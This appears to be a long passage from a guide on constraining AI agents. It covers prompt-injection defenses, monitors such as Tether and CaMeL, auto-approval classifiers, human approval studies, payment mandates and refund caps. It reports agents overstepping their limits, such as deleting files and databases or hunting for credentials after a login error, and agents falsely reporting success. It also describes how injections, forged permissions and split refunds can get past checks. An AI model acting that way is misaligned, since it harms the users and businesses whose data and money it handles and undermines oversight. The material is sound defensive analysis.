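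A good check also changes which model is the better choice. With both kinds of information but no blocking, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, 64.4%. Grok 4.20 passed only 17.0%, because it completed 79% of authorized requests but refused just 32% of unauthorized ones. Perfect blocking would raise Grok's score to 79%. It would barely raise the scores of GPT-5.4 and three other models, which already refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33 to 61% of authorized ones. Ranking the models by caution would therefore mislead an organization that has a strong check, though one without any check has to rely on the model's caution.

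The perfect check is partly hypothetical. For two of the three kinds of pair, it is a lookup in a permission list, which any harness could do. For the third kind, the memo and the 44 others like it, the check would have to identify which text caused the call.

The benchmark never executed a tool call. Most calls returned a one-line reply, and runs were limited to five turns, so the scores measure the models' decisions, not their effects. The set-up also caused some failures. With both kinds of information, 15% of failures on authorized requests were runs that reached the turn limit, and excluding them raises completion to 66.7%. Trusted labels were usually bare email addresses, while untrusted ones often carried a note, which may have given the models an extra clue. The tests date from April and May 2026, and several of the models are now old, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer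 models may complete more authorized requests, which would raise the limit on what blocking can achieve, but a system that blocks calls still could not complete more requests than the model does.

Siu and colleagues also planted forged labels and permissions inside documents. The models acted on them in 25 of 300 runs. Six models never did, while DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions. A check in the harness avoids this problem because it reads permissions from its own records rather than the conversation.

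### Prompt injection and where data came from

Whether an instruction is a prompt injection depends on whether its author may give the agent that task. In the memo pair, the same sentence is a legitimate task when a colleague writes it and an attack when an outsider does, so checking for suspicious phrasing, as many defenses do, cannot be enough. The outsider has no access to the client list but the agent does, so a successful injection makes the agent a confused deputy that uses its access on the outsider's behalf.

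To enforce that distinction, a system must track the origin of the text and data behind each call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the best-known early design, CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. A planning model gets only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model reads the untrusted documents and extracts facts from them, but has no tools and cannot send instructions to the planner. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.

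In the shop, the program might read the ticket, extract the amount and refund it. A customer who writes "also refund my last ten orders" in the ticket cannot add a step, because the planner is separate from the model that reads the ticket. But the customer could still write "the agreed amount is $400", and the reading model might extract 400. To protect against this, CaMeL records where every value came from and checks that record when a tool call uses the value. The shop could require that a refund's amount come from an employee's entry, and the interpreter would refuse a figure from the customer's message.

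CaMeL has several successors. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it runs, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to groups of agents that exchange messages.

A value from a trusted source can still be the wrong one. For example, the payment system might supply a genuine order number that belongs to a different customer. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) built 50 attacks in which the argument came from a trusted source but the user had not authorized it. A check on origin alone let all 50 through. A check in the style of CaMeL blocked all 50, but also rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks. Their own system, IntentFlow, blocked all 50 by checking each important argument against both its origin and a record of what the user asked for.

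In a further test with a live model, 17 of 110 attacks led to corrupted calls, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. The other 93 attacks produced nothing to block, so only these 17 cases are evidence that the check works. A check that missed one corrupted call in seven would still have about a 7% chance of blocking all 17.

The monitor in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) can also use a cruder method, which needs no record for each value: it takes away certain tools as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. For example, an agent that has opened a stranger's email could lose the ability to send messages. The rule is easy to verify, but a support agent reads strangers' messages all day, so applying the rule to its refund tool would make the agent useless to a shop.

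### Commands that do more than they say

Tracking values works when every action is a tool call with named arguments, but a coding agent usually has a tool that runs any command, and the command's text may reveal little about its effects. For example, the script that destroyed 48,218 files appeared to delete only a copy.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a command's text doesn't show whether it should be allowed. An agent uploads a harmless report to an approved website, then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. A monitor should allow the first upload and refuse the second.

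Tether, a system from Google DeepMind, runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system. It records the command's *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to a network. A local proxy intercepts outgoing network requests. Tether translates the record into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload" and compares these with the policy. If the policy allows the actions, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards them.

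Labels carry the history from one command to the next. If the inventory has the label "sensitive", copying it gives the report the same label:

new label of the copy = label of the source, combined with the label of the destination folder

The combination keeps the stricter of the two. The policy forbids uploading anything sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload, and it would also block it if the agent had first moved the data through several temporary files. Because Tether cannot track which bytes of a file a script used, it treats any script that reads one file and then writes another as having copied the first into the second. This avoids missing a transfer but causes some false blocks.

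On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. That scope excludes attacks that break no rule about where data goes. It also excludes attacks that work through things Tether does not trace in detail, such as a database query or a program already running in the background, though Tether can block access to those entirely. The test supplied labels for the sensitive files in each task. In real use, somebody has to label them and may not know which files are sensitive. PocketOS's founder, for example, did not know that the token in an unrelated file could delete a database.

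*AgentBouncer* (2026) intervenes at single system calls instead of whole commands, so it can refuse one harmful step and let the rest of a command continue. It handles known cases with a prepared profile and uses a language model to judge whether other steps are necessary and safe. This makes it more flexible than Tether, but it fails Anderson's third requirement because no one can test a language model completely. The model can also extend an approval from one file to everything in a parent folder, which saves time but makes a mistaken approval cover many more files.

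*Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where all data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, so it covers effects that the agent never declared as tool calls. The paper argues that when the origin of data or the user's intention is unclear, a monitor that can only allow or block has to err toward false blocks or missed actions. Kairos can hold an effect back and decide later. If it then refuses the effect, it has to tell the agent, which will otherwise continue as though the action had happened.

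### Isolation and the services inside it

A sandbox or a network filter can also limit an agent without judging individual actions. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the aim as capping the damage an agent could do, however likely a failure is. One of the simplest measures is to keep credentials outside the sandbox. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), says that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a user, an attacker or the model itself. The harness or a proxy adds the credential after the request leaves the sandbox. The agent may still be able to misuse the credential through permitted requests, but it cannot copy it or use it with another service.

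Network filters have a similar gap. A list of approved sites stops an agent from contacting a stranger's server, but an approved site may accept uploads from anyone, as in the Tether example. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted outbound routes led Anthropic to revise its designs.

Sandboxes have also failed through flaws in the services they exposed, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now aims to build its networks so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. Anderson's report explains the reasoning behind this aim. Programs exempt from the monitor's checks become part of the security mechanism, so they must be tamper-proof and fully testable themselves. A service that can reach the internet on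 an agent's behalf is exempt in this way, and software for installing packages is too large to meet that standard. It is safer to give such a service no open connection, or to put another check between it and the internet.

The small service that holds the Stripe key and accepts one-order tokens can come close to meeting all three of Anderson's requirements for refunds. Every refund has to pass through it, provided the agent cannot reach any other copy of a key with refund rights. It can run on a machine that the agent cannot change. It needs only a little code to find the order for the ticket, read the agreed amount from the ticketing system, add up what the shop has already refunded, and call Stripe only if the new refund keeps the total within the agreed amount. It would reject the $400 call whatever led the agent to make it. It would also pay $400 if an employee had typed that figure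 into the ticket, because it has no other record of what the shop agreed to refund.

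## Approval by people and by classifiers

The refund service can check each refund against an amount an employee has recorded, but many actions have no such record. A developer might tell a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. No fixed rule settles which branches the developer meant, or whether the request covers copies on a server shared with colleagues. Before the agent deletes anything, the harness can ask a person for approval or have a second model, often called a classifier, judge whether the user authorized the deletion. Both people and classifiers have to guess what the user wanted, so both make errors.

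### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every command and file change, and users who got tired of this could turn off all checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents auto mode as an option between these two. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward.

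Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a proposed action reaches a decision:

1. The harness applies the user's fixed rules. It ignores any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command.
2. It allows tools that only read or search.
3. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control.
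4. It sends everything else, including commands and web requests, to the classifier. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
5. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier considers the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't use them to sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes tool output, where an attacker could plant instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few extra facts, such as whether an upload's destination is public.

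More than twenty default rules describe what to block. One covers an agent that meets a login error and starts searching files for other credentials, as the PocketOS agent did. (That agent ran in Cursor, so auto mode played no part.)

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

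### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit one folder and run commands offline, and it needs approval only to go beyond that. A separate agent judges those requests (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). This reviewer can read shortened tool outputs and run read-only queries (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). It can therefore check who owns a job before Codex cancels it, but it may also read text that an attacker has planted.

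OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of the denied cases and asked the user in the other 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

In OpenAI's tests of its own product, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. OpenAI warns that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that the reviewer does not review actions inside the sandbox, so it cannot stop harm done there. Auto mode similarly does not review edits inside the project.

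### How well people check

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because if 20 of 10,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another design.

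A better test gives people a request that they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

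The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both checks would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved so many, because they approved about 83% even early in a session.

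The comparison is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers, who were not protecting their own projects, had less to lose than real users. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the testers or for auto mode in this study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers' knowledge of software is also unclear, since Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text and developers in a chart caption. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11%.

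People did better in an independent experiment with a different task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches. The prompts described each action in plain language, which probably helped.

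For a second group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that overstepped. Participants approved those 7 actions 46% of the time. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the overstepping actions, mostly because its members approved them when asked. Some participants may have wanted the actions they approved. In the group asked to review every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome.

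Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approve actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other users, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not.

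*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. The study did not measure code quality, so it could not show whether reviewers had become less careful or the agents' code had improved.

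Even an attentive person can approve a harmful command if the approval prompt doesn't show its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

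### Why tests of the same classifier disagree

Anthropic's first tests of auto mode used real work by its employees. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. That is about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also included only overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so it left out any that nobody noticed.

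In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorization. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorize overwriting the project's history.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, got very different results in an independent test in April. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and delete files or branches. The agent attempted 253 changes. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorized changes (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorized ones (19.8%).

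The sample explains part of the difference. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as a user's own job next to a colleague's with the same ticket number. They say their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's because everyday work contains fewer such traps.

Coverage explains a smaller part of the gap. In 93 of the 253 cases, the agent edited a project file, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, so all 51 harmful edits passed. The agent often made these edits because it could not find the usual command. In this test the files held the live state of the system, so the edits took effect before anyone could review them. Of the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

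The labels matter most for interpreting the 81%. Yang and colleagues reran the benchmark with newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. The figures can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. For instance, one user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

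Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Miss rates, which varied by product, fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell to 2–3%. The original miss rates were therefore high mostly because the requests left out limits that the checkers needed. An agent can still delete a colleague's files when a limit is missing, but these results suggest that stating the limits would prevent many of the misses.

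Using a stronger model did not reliably fix the problem. It did not improve Codex or Qwen Code. Replacing Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5 cut its misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the new model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents attempted. In 384 new runs with the limits in the request, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-bounds action. However, the limits were complete because Yang and colleagues took them from the answer key. A real user would have to think of them beforehand.

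| Test of auto mode | Missed | Falsely blocked | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' work | 17% | 0.4% | How does it do in one company's everyday use? |
| Anthropic, 1,053 testers | 11% | Not given | Does it stop obvious dangers more often than people do? |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% | 19.8% | How much gets through when requests are vague? |
| Ji and colleagues, classifier only | 70.3% | 31.9% | How well does the classifier judge the vague cases it sees? |
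| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 8% | 2% | How well does it apply a limit that the user has given? |

None of these tests involves an attacker. Separately, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models, and none succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. That result is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without permission checks. Willison still worries about a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in running a project's tests.

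### What the rates mean for 10,000 actions

If an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, Anthropic's first figures imply that the classifier would miss about 3 of the dangerous actions (17%) and block the other 17. It would also block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions (0.4%). About 40 of the 57 blocks would therefore be mistakes, despite the low false-block rate, because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones.

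| Rates used | Dangerous actions that pass | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first figures | 3 | 17 | 40 | 29% |
| Stress test, all actions | 16 | 4 | 1,976 | 0.2% |
| Stress test's misses with Anthropic's false blocks | 16 | 4 | 40 | 9% |

At the rate in the middle row, auto mode would reach its limit of twenty blocks after about 100 actions and go back to prompting the user for approval, so that row is not a realistic forecast for ordinary work.

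The last row describes a more plausible bad case, in which most work is clear but the dangerous actions come from vague requests. The user would see about 44 blocks, compared with 57 in the first row, and would have little reason to suspect that five times as many dangerous actions were getting through. A company has to examine a sample of the actions the classifier allowed to learn its miss rate, because counting blocks cannot reveal it.

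If people performed as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop only about 3 of the 20 dangerous actions. They might also have to answer thousands of prompts.

### When to ask a person

For routine actions, the case for automation is strong. A classifier doesn't tire, and people who get too many prompts often turn the checks off. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

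For rare, highly damaging actions, even a 10% miss rate may be too high, because deleting a single production database can outweigh the benefit of avoiding thousands of interruptions. The user may also know limits that the classifier doesn't have, such as whose files are safe to delete. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before critical changes.

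*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that a reviewer who gets five requests will read them more carefully than one who gets hundreds. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions, and in Yan's experiment, cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not lead people to block more. Neither study tested the arrangement that seems most promising, in which someone responsible for a system gets an occasional prompt explaining what an action would do to it.

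For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that approval prompts make clear what an action will do and whether the user can reverse it. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may simply be tired.

A sensible approach is to automate routine approvals and list the few actions that a person must always approve. Fixed rules should identify those actions, because a classifier that misses a danger would also fail to refer it to a person. In Claude Code, rules that require a person's approval take effect before the classifier evaluates the action, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

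In the shop, code can approve any refund that matches the agreed amount. A larger refund would go to an employee, who might have a good reason to allow it. A prompt that shows only `refund(40000)` makes it easy to approve the refund without checking it. The employee has a much better chance of catching the error if the prompt states that the agent wants to refund $400, that the shop agreed to $40, and that the agent cannot take the money back.

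## Spending limits, trial runs and undo

A person or classifier that approves refunds will sometimes approve one the shop doesn't owe. The shop can limit the loss by capping the amount before the money moves or by keeping a way to reverse the refund.

### From instruction to settlement

Payment companies have developed such limits mainly for agents that buy things. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user has authorized in *mandates*, signed statements that other parties can verify. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a certain pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, and then goes to bed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and the project's overview describe roughly these steps:

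1. The agent repeats the task back, and the user approves it on a *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model behind it.
2. The approval creates two open mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
3. The agent finds the shoes for $95, and the seller signs the contents and price of the cart.
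4. The agent signs two closed mandates, which apply only to that cart.
5. The company that holds the user's card details compares the payment mandate with the user's limits and releases a payment credential if they match. The seller checks the goods in the same way.
6. The seller's payment processor sends the charge to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it.
7. The agent receives signed receipts. The money reaches the seller later, at settlement.

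If the user is present, the user approves the final cart directly and the agent never signs on the user's behalf.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set. They include a range for each payment, a total budget, the number and frequency of payments, the permitted payees and the dates. The budget rule is

this payment + all earlier payments under the mandate ≤ budget

Whoever applies this rule must keep track of earlier payments. AP2 also forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second cart unless it has received a rejection for the first. The agent is supposed to follow that rule itself, but AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the rule protects the user only if the other parties also track how the mandate is used.

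The specification is inconsistent about units. It defines a payment's maximum as a whole number of cents, and one example writes a $200 limit as 20000. But another example gives the maximum as 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A developer who confused cents with dollars could set a cap a hundred times too high, much as the support agent could enter 40000 instead of 4000.

### Cards for agents

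The card networks attach similar limits to a substitute card number, called a token, which the agent gets instead of the real one. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a token that works once, up to a maximum amount, until an expiry date. OpenAI wrote the spec for a checkout feature it retired in March 2026.

Visa's newer arrangement with OpenAI ties the token to a particular agent. The user sets spending caps, limits which sellers the agent can buy from and decides which purchases need approval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Global News reports that the agent can use the card only with sellers that OpenAI has approved. Mastercard has one scheme, Agent Pay, for consumers' purchases and another, Agent Pay for Machines, for automated systems that pay one another.

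A prepaid balance is a simpler limit. Fortune (2026) describes PayBox, a wallet from the payments company MoonPay that users load with money for their Claude or ChatGPT agent to spend. If the agent can't refill the wallet, it can't lose more than the user put in.

Common standards are at an early stage. In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related framework for recording what users authorized. A working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa is now developing specifications from both contributions (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The AP2 version Google released that month added support for payments made while the user is absent (Nawrocki, 2026).

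Consumer products have been slower to allow such payments. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expected people to approve most agents' purchases at first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, still asks the user to approve every purchase. Approval is a safeguard only to the extent that people check what they are approving, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

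### Who bears the loss

An agent can stay within every limit and still buy the wrong thing. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent planning a family vacation on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorized the spending, and the sellers delivered exactly what the agent ordered. A signed mandate can prove that the user set the limit, but not that the agent understood the request.

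Wagman writes that no rule currently decides who bears such a loss. AP2's mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, but its specification leaves resolving the dispute to others. A Visa executive told Global News that the company will ask, as usual, whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the seller processed it correctly. The executive conceded that this might change for cases where both answers are yes, which arguably include the vacation.

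PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. A panelist at the same event, an enforcement attorney from New York, said that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, but that opinion isn't binding. For now, the user has usually already paid and has to persuade someone else to cover the loss.

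Wagman suggests assigning each kind of loss in advance, for example to whoever could have prevented it most easily. Card companies did something similar when they made whichever party had not adopted chip cards bear certain fraud losses. Under that test, the AI provider would probably pay for the wrong weekend. The hotel is a harder case because the user could have prevented that mistake with one sentence about the beach. Mastercard's technology chief, Ed McLaughlin, instead emphasizes prevention. He says in Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that people should be able to refuse a purchase even when an agent goes rogue. That does not settle who pays for a purchase that nobody refused.

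### An agent with a real budget

Anthropic's Project Vend shows how an agent can lose money through decisions it is allowed to make. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, where it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to customers who argued for them. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with just under $800.

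A cap on each purchase would have stopped few of these losses, since many came from prices that were too low, but the starting money limited the total loss. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added another agent as manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager still approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The project involved one small business whose customers enjoyed testing it, so it can't show how often agents make bad decisions in general.

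### A $50 cap on refunds

The online shop's agent pays refunds from the shop's account, so the shop bears any loss. Suppose the shop limits the agent to $50 per refund and $500 per day, and sends larger refunds to an employee. The mistaken $400 refund would then fail. If the agent refunded $50 instead of the agreed $40, the mistake would cost the shop $10. If the shop owed nothing, it would lose at most $50 per refund and $500 per day, however many refunds the agent attempted.

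The $500 limit is per day, so an error that nobody notices for 30 days could cost $15,000. If the count restarts at midnight, the agent could also pay out $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period would prevent the second problem.

The agent could also get $400 to the customer by making eight $50 refunds on the same order. Each refund is within the cap, and the day's total stays below $500. The agent might do this without intending to evade the rule. If the harness refuses the first call and suggests trying other arguments, a smaller amount is an obvious next thing to try.

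The shop can test for this in its sandbox by requesting one $400 refund, then eight $50 refunds on the same order, and then eight $50 refunds on each of its 1,000 orders. The table shows the total paid under three sets of rules.

| Rules | One $400 refund | Eight $50 refunds on one order | Eight $50 refunds on each of 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 per refund | $0 | $400 | $400,000 |
| $50 per refund and $500 per day | $0 | $400 | $500 a day |
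| The same, and $50 in total per order | $0 | $50 | $500 a day |

The cap per refund does not by itself reduce the worst case of $400,000. All three sets of rules would pass a test that tried only the single large refund, so the shop would overestimate its protection. Like AP2's budget, the total per order counts earlier payments.

The program also has to count correctly when calls arrive together. Suppose the agent has already refunded $450 today and sends two $50 refunds at the same moment. If the program checks both before it records either, each appears to bring the total to $500, so both go through and the shop pays $550. The program should check the total and reserve the amount in one step.

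The daily cap also keeps the agent from issuing many legitimate refunds. A shop with 1,000 refunds a month handles about 33 a day. If they average $40, the agent reaches the cap after 12 and leaves the other 21 to employees. A cap of $1,500 would cover a normal day's refunds but triple the largest daily loss. The limit on the total per order rarely interferes with legitimate refunds of this size.

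### Fixing the amount and the recipient

A cap allows any amount below it. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a system that can instead allow one exact payment. Before the agent reads any untrusted material, a separate language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls. A payment might look like this:

- tool: send money
- recipient: the exact value in the request
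- amount: the exact value in the request
- uses: 1

ToolFence calls such values *attested*, meaning they come from the user's authenticated request or from a trusted record. Ordinary code then compares every call with the list. In the shop, the list could allow one $40 refund on a specific order. The code would refuse a $50 refund because the amount differs, and a second $40 refund because the agent has used up its permission. ToolFence counts uses, not dollars, but when each use has a fixed amount, limiting the number of uses also limits the total.

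The code reserves a use before it sends the call, which prevents two simultaneous calls from sharing one permission. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the reservation stays in place until someone finds out. This would prevent a retry from issuing a $40 refund twice.

TraceGrant (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also limits the number of calls and records progress through the task. Before the agent starts, it writes a contract stating which actions the task permits and requires, where each important value may come from, and what counts as completion. After each action, it compares what the tool did with what it had authorized. The agent may report the task as finished only when every required step has passed this check. When Liao and colleagues injected faults such as failed or incomplete actions, TraceGrant accepted none of the false reports of success.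 Without the check on individual actions, it accepted 58%.

Both papers tested prompt injection. In the table, each pair gives the figure without the system and then with it.

| System, test and agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence, AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
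| ToolFence, AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |
| TraceGrant, AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.6% → 0% | 85.3% → 80.7% | 73.1% → 77.3% |
| TraceGrant, ASB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.0% → 0% | 84.0% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 83.0% |

The loss of ordinary work is small in every row. On a sample from AgentDojo, tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence and 1.32 times as long with TraceGrant. The rows can't be used to rank the two systems because the agents' models and the attacks differed.

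ToolFence's protection depends heavily on checking values as well as tools. In a test on ASB with another model, removing the value checks raised the attackers' success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. AgentLAB remains difficult because its attacks spread instructions over several records, making a harmful step look necessary for the work. The separate model that reviews requests for extra permissions can then approve too much.

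The zeros for TraceGrant come from fixed attacks not adapted to it. Liao and colleagues also designed attacks with full knowledge of the system and tried them on 100 high-risk cases. Two succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had put a different account number and an amount of 250. TraceGrant accepted both values because they came from the file the user had named. ToolFence has a similar limit. In one test, all five unauthorized calls it let through came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

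The other successful attack on TraceGrant used a notice about a rent increase. The contract specified the source of the new amount but not the source of the recipient, an optional argument, so the attacker could change the account. Yet Liao and colleagues had checked the contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks against references that two people had prepared, and found none that permitted too much. The references evidently had the same gap, so agreement with them was weaker evidence of safety than it appeared.

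A monetary cap would complement both systems because it doesn't depend on where a value came from. A $200 limit per payment would have blocked the false bill for 250, even though the bill's origin passed every check. Neither paper measures how much money the remaining attacks could take, and an attack that moves $10 counts the same as one that moves $10,000. Liao and colleagues also leave long-running tasks to future work, so the results do not show how well a budget holds over days or across several agents.

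### Trial runs

Data and code have no natural equivalent of a $50 cap, but an agent can often try a change somewhere harmless first, such as a staging copy. A staging copy protects the live system only if the agent's credentials don't work outside the copy, which was not true at PocketOS. The copy also has to resemble the original, because a script that works on ten fake orders may still fail on an order with two payments.

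A *dry run* lists the changes a command would make without making them. For the script that mistakenly refunds 1,000 orders, a dry run would show a total of $400,000, which a person or a simple rule could easily catch. The program must leave everything unchanged during the dry run, which the Prisma command in the July database reset failed to do. The data may also change between the dry run and the real run, so the program should carry out the approved list instead of calculating a new one.

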